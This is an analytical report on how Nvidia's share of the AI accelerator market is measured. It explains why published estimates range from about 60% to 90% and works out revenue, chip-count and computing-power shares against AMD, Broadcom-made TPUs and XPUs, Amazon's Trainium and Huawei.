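# Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market against AMD and custom chips: how it is measured and where it stands

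## Deciding what to count: why published shares run from 65% to 90%

An AI accelerator is a data center chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators, but published estimates of its share range from just over 60% to roughly 90%. In August 2026, Bloomberg News put the share at roughly 90% in *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026), carried by the investment site Advisor Perspectives. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, gave around 80% in November. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives approximately 70%. The research group Epoch AI, which counts computing power, estimates more than 60%.

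The published shares mostly measure different things, so a reader who wants to use one has to find out what its maker counted.

### The suppliers

Nvidia sells merchant GPUs, meaning accelerators that any buyer can order. Its current lines are Blackwell and Rubin, and its CUDA software ties customers' code to its hardware. AMD, the second-largest maker of GPUs, competes for the same buyers with its Instinct line.

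The other large suppliers make custom chips, or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which are accelerators designed by or for one large company. Google has the oldest big program and has developed its tensor processing unit (TPU) with the chip designer Broadcom since 2014. Google now also lets outside customers run TPUs in their own data centers, which makes the chip look a little more like a merchant product, but most estimators still count it as custom. Broadcom calls the custom accelerators it develops with customers XPUs, and by May 2026 it had confirmed six XPU customers, among them Meta and OpenAI.

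Amazon's Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium chip with help from Marvell and Alchip. Amazon had deployed more than a million Trainium processors by December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Microsoft began deploying its Maia 200 in January 2026. Meta uses hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips for Facebook and Instagram. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are all hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center operators, and all still buy from Nvidia. About a quarter of Amazon's capital spending goes to Nvidia.

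Huawei, with its Ascend chips, serves mainly the Chinese market, where US export controls keep out Nvidia's best products.

All of these companies except Huawei rely on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC also packages the processor and memory together using a method called CoWoS, and its CoWoS capacity limits how many accelerators those companies can ship.

An estimator has to decide which company to credit for a custom chip. Epoch AI attributes TPUs to Google and Trainium to Amazon, since those companies design and use the chips. An estimate built from company accounts will more naturally credit Broadcom or Marvell, because they book the sales. Either choice is defensible, but adding Google's TPUs to Broadcom's TPU revenue counts the same chips twice and understates Nvidia's share.

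### The choices, and which way each one pushes

Estimates of Nvidia's share depend first on what is measured: revenue, chips or computing power. Measuring revenue raises Nvidia's share because Nvidia charges more. A high-end chip sells for about $30,000, at a gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of some 75%, roughly 20 points above its nearest rivals. Many custom chips have no market price. For the TPUs Google uses itself, estimators have to use what Google pays Broadcom and other suppliers, or guess. Counting chips lowers Nvidia's share once custom chips are included, since a modest in-house processor counts as much as an Nvidia Blackwell. Measuring computing power tends to give a share in between. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI calculates from each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Peak speed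 is a specification, and real workloads come closer to it on some chips than on others.

Published shares also differ in the period they cover. A share of sales is a supplier's portion of the chips shipped or sold in one period, while a share of installed stock is its portion of all chips delivered up to a given date. Share of stock changes more slowly because it includes earlier deliveries. It will therefore be higher than Nvidia's share of the current quarter's sales when the company is losing market share, and lower when it is gaining.

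Scope is probably the main reason published shares differ. If only merchant GPUs count, Nvidia's competitors are AMD and, to a small extent, Intel, and its share is 90% or higher. The European Commission used this scope when it reviewed Nvidia's purchase of the software firm Run:ai. In a statement carried by EU Reporter, it defined the market as discrete GPUs for data centers and found that Nvidia likely holds a dominant position. That scope suited the case because Run:ai makes software for managing GPUs. The Dutch research organization SOMO interprets the Commission's merger investigations as showing that Nvidia has long held more than 80 to 90% of that market.

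Counting custom chips lowers Nvidia's share, and some researchers include even more kinds of chips. The research firm Omdia counts GPUs, custom chips, special-purpose merchant chips such as Huawei's Ascend, reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), and ordinary processors with built-in AI circuitry. Companies other than Nvidia account for much of what the extra categories add to the total.

Including networking equipment can raise or lower Nvidia's share. Nvidia sells switches and cables as well as chips; IDC (2026), a market research firm, put its Ethernet switch revenue at $2.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Treating all of Nvidia's data center revenue as chip revenue, while counting only chips for its rivals, inflates its share. The share falls if the market includes all data center switching, because Nvidia has only 21.5% of the Ethernet segment.

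Server sales are an imperfect measure of accelerator share. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports $87.4 billion of revenue from GPU servers in the second quarter of 2026, but that revenue goes to the companies that sold the servers and also covers memory, processors and casing. Counting servers instead can bias the shares in either direction, depending on how many accelerators each maker's machines hold.

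The last choice is whether to include China. Leaving it out raises Nvidia's share, because Nvidia does worse there than elsewhere. IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia had 55% of them, Chinese makers together 41% and AMD 4%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei alone shipped about 812,000. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese makers had passed half of their home market by July 2026.

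### The same shipments, three shares

An invented year shows how far the choice of measure alone can carry an estimate. Suppose the industry ships 10 million accelerators, as follows.

| Supplier | Chips | Price per chip | Revenue | H100-equivalents per chip | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 6.0 million | $30,000 | $180 billion | 2 | 12.0 million |
| AMD | 0.5 million | $20,000 | $10 billion | 1 | 0.5 million |
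| Custom chips | 3.5 million | $10,000 | $35 billion | 1 | 3.5 million |
| Total | 10.0 million | | $225 billion | | 16.0 million |
| **Nvidia's share** | **60%** | | **80%** | | **75%** |

Nobody has made a mistake here. Nvidia has 60% of the chips, 75% of the computing power and 80% of the money.

Without custom chips, Nvidia's share of revenue becomes $180 billion out of $190 billion, or 95%, and its share of chips becomes 6 million out of 6.5 million, or 92%. The three measures, which were 20 points apart, now nearly agree, because the custom chips were cheaper and slower. With custom chips included again, Nvidia's share of revenue would rise from 80% to 82% if it also sold $5,000 of networking with each chip and no networking revenue were added for other companies. If Nvidia had shipped 3 million of the 4 million chips delivered in all earlier years, it would have 9 million of the 14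 million chips installed, or 64%, compared with 60% of current sales.

### What the published estimates counted

The highest well-known figure is 98%, Nvidia's share of data center GPU shipments in 2023. The analyst firm TechInsights found that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million of the 3.85 million GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, as Data Center Dynamics (2024) reported. Nvidia's share was about the same in 2022, when the three companies shipped 2.67 million in total. The figure measures unit sales of merchant GPUs only, so it excludes Google's TPUs.

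The count also seems to include many small cards. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024) cites TechInsights' figure of $36.2 billion for Nvidia's revenue from those GPUs. That works out at about $9,600 each, far below the price of a flagship chip. Tom's Hardware soon changed the definition, calling the 98% a "revenue share" in the headline of *Nvidia shipped 3.76M data center GPUs in 2023*.

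TechInsights also published a much lower figure for 2023. Its *Data-Center AI Chip Market* put the market at $17.7 billion and gave Nvidia 65% of it, Intel 22% and AMD 11%. Nvidia's part would then be about $11.5 billion, less than a third of the $36.2 billion above, so the two studies cannot have covered the same goods. Intel's 22% suggests that this study included server processors used for AI, and the small total suggests that it valued bare chips instead of finished boards, but the public summary confirms neither. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) estimates the 2025 market at $220 billion, including $58 billion in the third quarter. That total covers "AI-driven processor chips and accelerator cards", a wider category than accelerators alone, and the summary gives no share for Nvidia.

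Liang and Ke's 2024 article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, *Nvidia dominates AI-driven data center processor market*, put Nvidia's share between 58% and 70%, depending on whether one counts revenue or shipments. They ranked Google third because of its TPUs. In TechInsights' 65% count, all companies outside the top three together held less than 3%, which leaves very little room for Google. Similar estimates of Nvidia's share of much the same market can therefore rest on quite different lists of companies.

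When Hopper was Nvidia's leading generation, Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, expected the company to keep 75 to 90% of the AI computing market over the following five years, according to TipRanks' *Nvidia Stock*, which put the share at that time above 90%. In April 2026, Mizuho put Nvidia's share of data center chips for training and inference above 75%, according to Munene's *NVIDIA Holds Near $200 as Mizuho Reaffirms Outperform Rating*. Neither article explains how the share was measured. "Above 75%" is only a floor, and nearly every other estimate that measures the market in dollars also exceeds that figure.

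Figures near 80% date back to at least July 2024, when Fortune (2024) put Nvidia's share "above 80%, according to estimates" and named only Intel and AMD as rivals. Koh's "around 80%" also rests on unnamed industry estimates. IDC is the only identifiable source of a current figure near 80%. It puts Nvidia near 81% of the AI data center chip market for 2026, according to SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*, an automated summary for investors that does not specify whether IDC measured revenue or the number of chips. IDC's method is not public. The figure would fit a revenue share that includes custom chips, but that is a guess based on its size.

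Morgan Stanley's March 2026 estimate is better specified because it clearly measures revenue and includes custom chips. The bank put Nvidia at roughly 85% of AI processor revenue, custom chips above 10% and AMD below 5%. This estimate too comes second-hand, through the research site AIMultiple.

Bloomberg's August article puts Nvidia's share at 90% without citing a source or describing a method, but its other numbers allow a rough check. Analysts expected Nvidia to report $92 billion of revenue for the quarter. AMD's data center revenue was $6.7 billion, and Broadcom expected to sell $56 billion of AI chips over the year, an average of $14 billion a quarter. Nvidia's share of the combined revenue is 93% when compared with AMD alone and 82% when Broadcom is added. These figures are imprecise because Nvidia's revenue includes networking and gaming, AMD's includes ordinary server processors,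 and Amazon's chips are missing. Still, 90% is much easier to reach if custom chips are excluded. SOMO's statement that Nvidia holds more than 90% in 2026 fits this explanation, because the competitors it names are AMD and Intel.

The 70% figure is shakier. Tom's Hardware names no source for it, but its next sentence says that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. That number matches a January forecast by the research firm TrendForce, *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026). I-Connect007's reprint of the forecast puts the GPU share at 69.7%. If "approximately 70%" comes from this forecast, which nobody has confirmed, it counts servers rather than chips and includes GPUs from all makers, including AMD. Nvidia's own share on that count would be lower. By April, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) had raised the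 GPU share to just over 70% because delays to Meta's in-house chip had increased demand for GPUs.

The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Scaling the Silicon* cites an estimate by the research firm IDTechEx that GPUs accounted for 82% of AI chip revenue in 2024. That figure is also the share of a type of chip, and readers could easily mistake it for Nvidia's.

Confusing these measures matters most when someone treats two differently measured shares as a trend. Kindig (2026), in *Nvidia Fiscal Q2*, cites unnamed industry researchers who expect Nvidia's share to fall from roughly 90% in the Hopper and Blackwell generations to around 70% by the end of 2026. If the 90% is a share of merchant GPU revenue and the 70% is a share of AI servers, most of that fall could come from the change in measure rather than from customers changing suppliers.

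## Working out revenue shares from company accounts

Company accounts can be used to calculate revenue shares without relying on estimates whose methods are unpublished. The calculation uses revenue over the same three months from Nvidia's accelerators (N), Broadcom's XPUs (X), AMD's Instinct chips (A) and Marvell's custom accelerators (M). Nvidia's share is N ÷ (N + X + A + M). Only Broadcom publishes a figure close to the one needed, so an estimator has to work out the other three from larger totals. The example below covers May to July 2026, the latest quarter for which both Nvidia and Broadcom have reported results.

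### How far to trust Nvidia's filings

Nvidia's number is by far the largest of the four, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is reportedly investigating the company's accounting. According to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. The Wall Street Journal could not establish the inquiry's precise focus.

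In 2025 Nvidia began assigning sales to the country where a customer has its headquarters instead of the country of the billing address, and Singapore disappeared from its revenue breakdown. It is unclear whether the SEC is looking at this change. The change moves revenue between countries but leaves the worldwide total the same, so it doesn't affect the calculation here. It would affect one that excludes China.

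Nvidia disclosed on December 4, 2026 that it would be late with its 10-Q, the detailed quarterly report to the SEC, for the three months to October 25. It also withdrew its earlier conclusion that its controls over financial reporting were effective in January 2026. Gerut (2026) reported in *Nvidia is probing its ex-sales chief for his relationship* that investors should not rely on the auditor's opinion of those controls either. The weaknesses were that senior managers failed to disclose relationships and that hotline complaints never reached the right people. Nvidia has found no resulting errors in its published accounts, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026).

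A review of certain shipments in Taiwan could change Nvidia's reported revenue. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) reports that Nvidia is checking whether the shipments complied with US rules and whether they affect its accounts. For now the published revenue stands, but with less assurance than usual.

### Nvidia: taking out the networking

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 26, 2026, of which $89.0 billion came from data centers. The other $7.2 billion came from Edge Computing, Nvidia's name for a category that includes PCs, game consoles, cars and robots. That revenue does not count toward its share of the accelerator market.

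The $89.0 billion still includes switches and cables, which are harder to subtract since Nvidia changed how it reports revenue. Until January 2026 it reported five markets, according to the notes to Our World in Data's (2026) revenue series. It now reports two, and divides data center revenue by type of buyer, with hyperscale customers in one group and AI clouds, industry and other enterprises in the other. When it made the change, Nvidia also split data center revenue the old way for the quarter to April, into $60.4 billion from compute and $14.8 billion from networking. Its August press release gives only the data center total. The chief financial officer's commentary and the 10-Q are worth checking for the split before assuming one.

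Assuming networking kept the 19.7% of data center revenue it had in the April quarter, compute revenue was $71.4 billion. But networking had been growing faster than compute, by 35% in a quarter against 18%. If it grew by 35% again, compute revenue was closer to $69 billion.

Nvidia's compute revenue includes ordinary processors (CPUs), software and cloud services as well as accelerators. Epoch AI puts software and cloud at about $2 billion in 2024, against roughly $100 billion of compute revenue, so the distortion has been small. It may grow now that Nvidia is marketing its Vera CPU for running AI agents.

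Nvidia's new split by buyer does not help with networking, but the recast figures do show hyperscale revenue more than doubling in the year to the April quarter, from $17.6 billion to $37.9 billion, while revenue from other data center customers rose 74%. The hyperscale group includes the companies with the largest custom chip programs, and they were not buying less from Nvidia.

### Broadcom, AMD and Marvell

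Broadcom's XPU revenue is easier to work out than other companies' accelerator revenue. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter to August 2, and XPUs made up 73% of that, or $12.2 billion, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). The remaining $4.5 billion came from AI networking. The percentage needs updating every quarter. Epoch AI used 65 to 70% for 2024 and 2025, but applying 65% to this quarter would give only $10.9 billion.

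CRN reports that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers, but Epoch AI's cost model for the TPU includes memory in what Broadcom sells. If customers buy the memory separately, $12.2 billion understates what they spend on custom accelerators, whereas Nvidia's revenue includes the memory on its GPUs.

AMD reports its Instinct chips in a data center segment that also includes its server processors. For 2024, it disclosed more than $5 billion of Instinct revenue, about 40% of the segment's $12.6 billion. Epoch AI's table of chip sales is compatible with this, implying about $3.4 billion for the first nine months of 2024, with quarterly sales rising from under $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion. The table doesn't independently confirm AMD's figure, because Epoch AI's AMD model starts from AMD's own revenue disclosures.

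The 2026 estimate starts from the $6.7 billion of data center revenue that Bloomberg reported in August, presumably for April to June. Forty percent of that is about $2.7 billion. This is rough, because new Instinct models would raise the proportion and strong sales of server processors would lower it.

Marvell's custom chip revenue is even harder to isolate, because its data center business also includes optical and networking parts. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's chip program is reportedly much less lucrative for Marvell and Alchip than the TPU is for Broadcom. The example uses a placeholder of $1 billion for Marvell, not a reported result.

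### Lining up the calendars

Fiscal quarters with the same number can cover different months at different companies. Nvidia's third quarter of fiscal 2027 ran from August to October 2026, while Broadcom's third quarter of fiscal 2026 ended on August 2. Matching the two would compare Nvidia's sales with Broadcom's from an earlier period and inflate Nvidia's share. The correct match for Broadcom's third quarter is Nvidia's second, which ended a week earlier.

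AMD follows the calendar year, so its nearest quarter ended about a month before theirs. One remedy is interpolation, which Epoch AI uses to put chip sales on calendar quarters. To estimate Nvidia's data center revenue for April to June, take a third of the February to April figure and two thirds of the May to July figure:

$75.2 billion ÷ 3 + $89.0 billion × 2/3 = $84.4 billion

The one-month mismatch hardly matters for AMD here. If Instinct sales were growing by 20% a quarter, moving them forward a month would add less than $0.2 billion. A month's error would matter more for Broadcom, whose AI revenue grew by about 50% in a single quarter, or roughly 14% a month.

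### The share for May to July 2026

The table gives the result twice, first for accelerators alone and then with Nvidia's networking left in.

| Supplier | Accelerators only | Share | Nvidia's networking left in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $71.4 billion | 81.8% | $89.0 billion | 84.8% |
| Broadcom (XPUs) | $12.2 billion | 14.0% | $12.2 billion | 11.6% |
| AMD (Instinct, estimated) | $2.7 billion | 3.1% | $2.7 billion | 2.6% |
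| Marvell (placeholder) | $1.0 billion | 1.1% | $1.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Total | $87.3 billion | | $104.9 billion | |

Nvidia's share of accelerator revenue is about 82%. Counting its networking revenue but not Broadcom's adds three points, but there is no good reason to treat the two companies differently. Counting networking for both brings Broadcom's figure to $16.7 billion and Nvidia's share back down to 81%.

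The lopsided version gives Nvidia 85%, Broadcom 12% and AMD 3%, which looks very much like Morgan Stanley's March estimate. The bank may have used Nvidia's whole data center revenue too, though the resemblance doesn't prove it.

Only large accounting errors would change the 82% estimate much. Each extra $1 billion of rival revenue lowers it by slightly less than a point, so doubling the Marvell placeholder would change little, while adding $3 billion for separately purchased memory would lower it by nearly three points. Counting AMD's entire data center segment, including server processors, still leaves Nvidia at 78%. A correction to Nvidia's own accounts would have to remove about $4.5 billion of compute revenue, or about 6%, to lower the share by one point.

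For August to October 2026, Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 21% on the previous quarter. Broadcom had forecast AI revenue of $21.7 billion for its matching quarter, up 30%. If networking made up the same proportion of each company's figure as before, Nvidia's share against Broadcom alone would slip slightly, from 85.4% to 84.5%, even though its data center revenue grew by more than Broadcom's total AI revenue for May to July.

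### Chips with no price, and chips with two

The table leaves out the Trainium chips that Amazon installs in its own data centers, because they have no sale price. Amazon's accounts show revenue from renting out computing time, which also pays for buildings, electricity and staff.

One solution is to count the chips at cost. According to Epoch AI's rough timeline, Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025. Epoch cites a unit cost of about $4,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. At that cost, the chips would add $1.3 billion a quarter and lower Nvidia's share by about a percentage point. This method requires removing Marvell's Trainium revenue, because the chips' cost already includes Amazon's payments to Marvell. It also favors Nvidia, because it counts Amazon's chips at cost and Nvidia's at full price.

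TPUs can be double counted, and outside customers add to the risk. Broadcom is delivering TPUs for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and plans to supply one gigawatt's worth in 2026. The same chip can therefore appear in Broadcom's sales, Google's TPU program and Anthropic's computing budget. The safest rule is to count only Broadcom's sale.

The calculation also excludes Chinese makers such as Huawei, so the 82% is Nvidia's share among four American suppliers. Its share of the world market must be somewhat lower.

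### Why revenue flatters Nvidia

Gross margins show how far Nvidia's higher prices raise its share of revenue. Nvidia's margin was 75.0% in the July quarter. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's margin on TPUs at around 60%, with a plausible range of 50 to 65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at Broadcom's margin and $4,000 at Nvidia's.

Nvidia does not publish a price list, so its GPU prices come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Epoch AI works with these ranges:

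| GPU | Price per GPU |
|---|---|
| A100 (2022–2023) | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 (2023) | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 (2025) | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20, made for China (2024) | $10,000–15,000 |
| B200 in GB200 systems | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 in GB300 systems | $38,000–49,000 |

Huang put sales of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) outside China at 4 million GPUs and $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU. Epoch AI's revenue model implies a price closer to $30,000. The gap may come from rounding, or from server parts and lesser GPUs that the model counts as Hopper revenue.

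Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300. In March 2024 Huang put its price at $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices the chip's gross margin would be 79 to 84%, higher than Nvidia's average.

To remove the effect of margins, reprice the XPUs as if Nvidia had sold them. At a 60% margin, Broadcom's $12.2 billion of XPU revenue covers $4.9 billion of production cost. Goods with that cost would bring in $19.5 billion at a 75% margin:

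$12.2 billion × (1 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = $19.5 billion

Replacing $12.2 billion with $19.5 billion in the table raises the total to $94.6 billion and lowers Nvidia's share from 82% to 75%. This estimate depends heavily on Broadcom's margin. Nvidia's share would be 72% if that margin were 50%, and 77% if it were 65%. Repricing AMD's chips too, assuming AMD's margin is 20 points below Nvidia's, lowers the 75% estimate to 74%.

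This method compares production costs, because dividing every supplier's cost by the same number leaves the shares unchanged. Production cost is a fairer guide than revenue to how much hardware each supplier delivered, but it doesn't measure how much useful work the hardware does. The method also assumes that Nvidia earns its company-wide margin on accelerators.

### What the margin reveals about market power

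Some of the 15-point gap probably reflects Nvidia's market power, meaning its ability to charge more than competition would allow. But a high gross margin also has other causes, such as scarcity. Epoch AI's price range for the H100 and H200 was highest in 2023, when buyers reportedly faced a widespread shortage, and had fallen by about $5,000 two years later. The arrival of Blackwell would also have lowered the older chips' prices, so the easing of the shortage does not explain the whole drop.

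Nvidia sells little software directly, but CUDA makes its chips more useful, and customers pay for it through the price of the hardware. Gross margin leaves out the research and development spending behind both the chips and the software. Operating margin accounts for that spending, and Nvidia's was 66% in the July quarter. Broadcom's was 54% under standard accounting rules. On the companies' own adjusted figures, Broadcom is slightly ahead, at 68% to Nvidia's 66%, but their definitions differ and Broadcom also has a large software business. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts to stop focusing on gross margin after growing XPU sales had weighed on it, according to CRN.

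Sales of complete systems can raise or lower Nvidia's margin. A complete rack brings in more revenue per GPU, but some of its parts may be less profitable than the GPU. In *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, Blackwood (2026) connects the small fall in Nvidia's margin, to 74.8% in the October quarter, with racks that combine components with different cost structures.

One-off charges can outweigh the other influences on gross margin. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia's gross margin was only about 61% because it took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips. Without the charge, it would have been about 71%. The fall in margin and its recovery within a few months did not reflect a change in Nvidia's hold on its customers.

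The level of Nvidia's gross margin is thus poor evidence by itself, and how it changes as rivals grow is a better guide. In the year to the July quarter, Broadcom's AI revenue more than tripled, while Nvidia's gross margin rose from 72.4% to 75.0%. Custom chips may have reduced Nvidia's share, but they had not yet forced it to accept lower margins.

Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71 to 72% on revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027. It beat its previous margin forecast of 74.0% by almost a point, so the drop may prove smaller. Blackwood lists memory costs among the pressures on AI systems. Custom chips need memory too, and if higher memory costs explain the lower forecast, Nvidia's margin could fall by three points even if no customer switched to a rival.

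## Counting chips and computing power

Counting chips keeps sellers' margins from affecting the comparison, but few suppliers publish how many they ship, so most counts are estimated with models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains one of these models in full. For Nvidia, AMD and Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts with revenue, splits it among chip types and divides each part by an estimated price. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a number the company disclosed. It then converts all the chips into H100-equivalents.

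Epoch AI's estimates are rough, with most 90% confidence intervals running from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

### How many TPUs Google bought in 2025

Broadcom had almost exactly $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its fiscal year 2025, which ended on November 2. About 65% of that came from XPUs, and analysts attribute roughly 90% of XPU revenue to Google:

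$20 billion × 0.65 × 0.90 = $11.7 billion

Google's 90% is the least certain input. As a check, Epoch AI scales up Google's estimated 2024 TPU spending of $7 to 7.5 billion by the 75% growth in Google's capital spending, which gives $12 to 13 billion. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 to 13 billion, so the $11.7 billion estimate is probably within about 10% of the actual figure.

The price per chip matters much more. Epoch AI estimates it by adding Broadcom's margin to the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and board. This gives about $4,100 for the v6e, a cheaper TPU built for inference (running finished models), and about $12,000 for the v7, also called Ironwood. At those prices, $11.7 billion would have bought 2.85 million chips if Google had bought only v6es, or 975,000 if it had bought only v7s. Another research firm put the v7's price at $8,000, at which the same money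 would have bought 1.46 million.

Launch dates largely indicate which TPUs were being made at a given time because, according to Epoch AI, production switches quickly from one generation to the next, with little overlap between chips of the same class. The v6e replaced the v5e around the end of 2024, and the v7 entered production only in the second half of 2025. In Epoch AI's January 2026 table of chip sales, the v6e accounts for 87% of the TPUs delivered between January and early November 2025, and the v7 for 3%. Adding two thirds of the deliveries from the last quarter of 2024, to match Broadcom's fiscal year, brings the total to about 2.8 million TPUs. Moving another 10% of the budget from the v6e to the v7 would cut the count by about 190,000.

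The choice between those two chips has much less effect on computing power. Spending the whole budget on the v6e gives 2.65 million H100-equivalents, and spending it all on the v7 gives 2.27 million, because the v7 costs about three times as much and is two and a half times as fast. The same budget would buy 4.3 million of the older v5e chips, but they would provide only 0.9 million H100-equivalents. When Epoch AI changed its model in January 2026 to assume faster moves to new generations, its estimate of TPU computing power rose by 36% but its chip count rose by only 5%, according to its *Changelog*.

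### What an H100-equivalent costs

The ratings and approximate prices below come from Epoch AI's sales table and price estimates:

| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.54 | $10,800 |
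| Google TPU v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

A dollar buys more than three times as much peak speed in a TPU v7 as in a B300. But Google pays Broadcom's price, and outside customers who rent TPUs from Google will pay more.

### Nvidia's 6 million Blackwells

Nvidia reports revenue every quarter but rarely gives unit numbers. The best check on any model of its shipments is a statement by Jensen Huang covering sales outside China up to October 2025. Huang gave figures of 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwells, but the Blackwell figure counted dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside each chip package. Each Blackwell GPU contains two dies, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs. Multiplying the 6 million by a GPU's rating of 2.5 H100-equivalents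 would therefore overstate Nvidia's Blackwell computing power by a factor of two.

Using its revenue model, Epoch AI estimated 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, about 15% too few, and 4.3 million Hoppers, slightly too many. It may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, the older generation. It may also have set Blackwell prices too high, because it used the prices of complete GB200 and GB300 systems and some customers bought cheaper versions. Epoch AI has not tried to fully resolve the difference. The missing 460,000 Blackwells amount to nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and adding them would raise Nvidia's share of the installed stock by about two percentage points.

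### Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

Amazon's chip count is now more reliable than most. The company announced with its results on February 5, 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the announcement came five weeks after the end of the year, so Epoch AI suggests a margin of error of about 10% when the figure is used for the end of 2025.

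A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated the total at 2.5 million. It started with two data centers that Amazon built largely for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, where satellite images and company statements pointed to about a million chips. It then had to guess what share of Amazon's Trainium2 fleet those sites held. A million chips is 40% of Epoch's total but nearly three quarters of Amazon's figure. The count at the two sites may have been right, but scaling it up to the whole fleet introduced the error.

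Amazon has described strong demand for the newer Trainium3, generally available since December 2025, but has not given a volume. Morgan Stanley forecast in February 2025 that TSMC would make about 180,000 that year, and Epoch AI left the chip out of its February 2026 model. Counts of Amazon's older chips are even less certain. Estimates of how many Trainium1 and Inferentia chips it added in 2024 range from about 200,000 to 1 million, but each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's speed. Even at the high figure, they would provide about a fifth of the computing power in Amazon's own chips.

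Most of the "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips that Meta had deployed by March 2026 are probably the older MTIA 100 and 200, which have a small fraction of an H100's speed. If there were 500,000 chips, each as fast as a TPU v5e, they would supply 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide by the end of 2025.

Meta's custom chip numbers should grow, but perhaps not soon. Shipments of Meta's and OpenAI's custom chips are increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. But deliveries on Meta's first large order under its new agreement with Broadcom will not start until the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

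Microsoft has given no usable number for Maia. Epoch AI says only that the company has deployed the chip "to some degree", and judges that Microsoft and Meta each make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon. It estimates that all the chip families it leaves out, including Maia, MTIA, Intel's Gaudi and the start-ups' products, probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If they provided the full 10%, a 65% share for Nvidia among the chips Epoch AI counts would fall to 59% of the total.

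### Nvidia's share of chips and of computing power

The shares below cover July to September 2025, the last complete quarter in Epoch AI's January table. They use the table's figures, except that Amazon's chip count is reduced to 325,000, half of the 650,000 Trainium2s that Epoch AI now assigns to the second half of the year. Spending means what customers paid for the chips, or what Google and Amazon paid their suppliers.

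| Supplier | Chips | Share | H100-equivalents | Share | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 | 42% | 2.37 million | 64% | $39.5 billion | 79% |
| Google | 781,000 | 32% | 0.80 million | 21% | $3.6 billion | 7% |
| Amazon | 325,000 | 13% | 0.22 million | 6% | $1.3 billion | 3% |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 8% | 0.13 million | 4% | $3.8 billion | 7% |
| AMD | 114,000 | 5% | 0.20 million | 5% | $2.1 billion | 4% |

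Nvidia sold fewer than half of the chips but received almost four fifths of the money. Without the Trainium2 correction, using the table's original figure of 575,000 for Amazon, Nvidia would have had 38% of the chips and 61% of the computing power.

The same table gives shares of the installed stock. With Trainium2 corrected, Nvidia had about 70% of all computing power delivered by the end of 2024 and 67% by the end of September 2025. Google's share rose from 14% to just under 18%. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI puts Nvidia at 65% and Google at 18%. Shares of the installed stock could change this quickly because about half of it was less than a year old.

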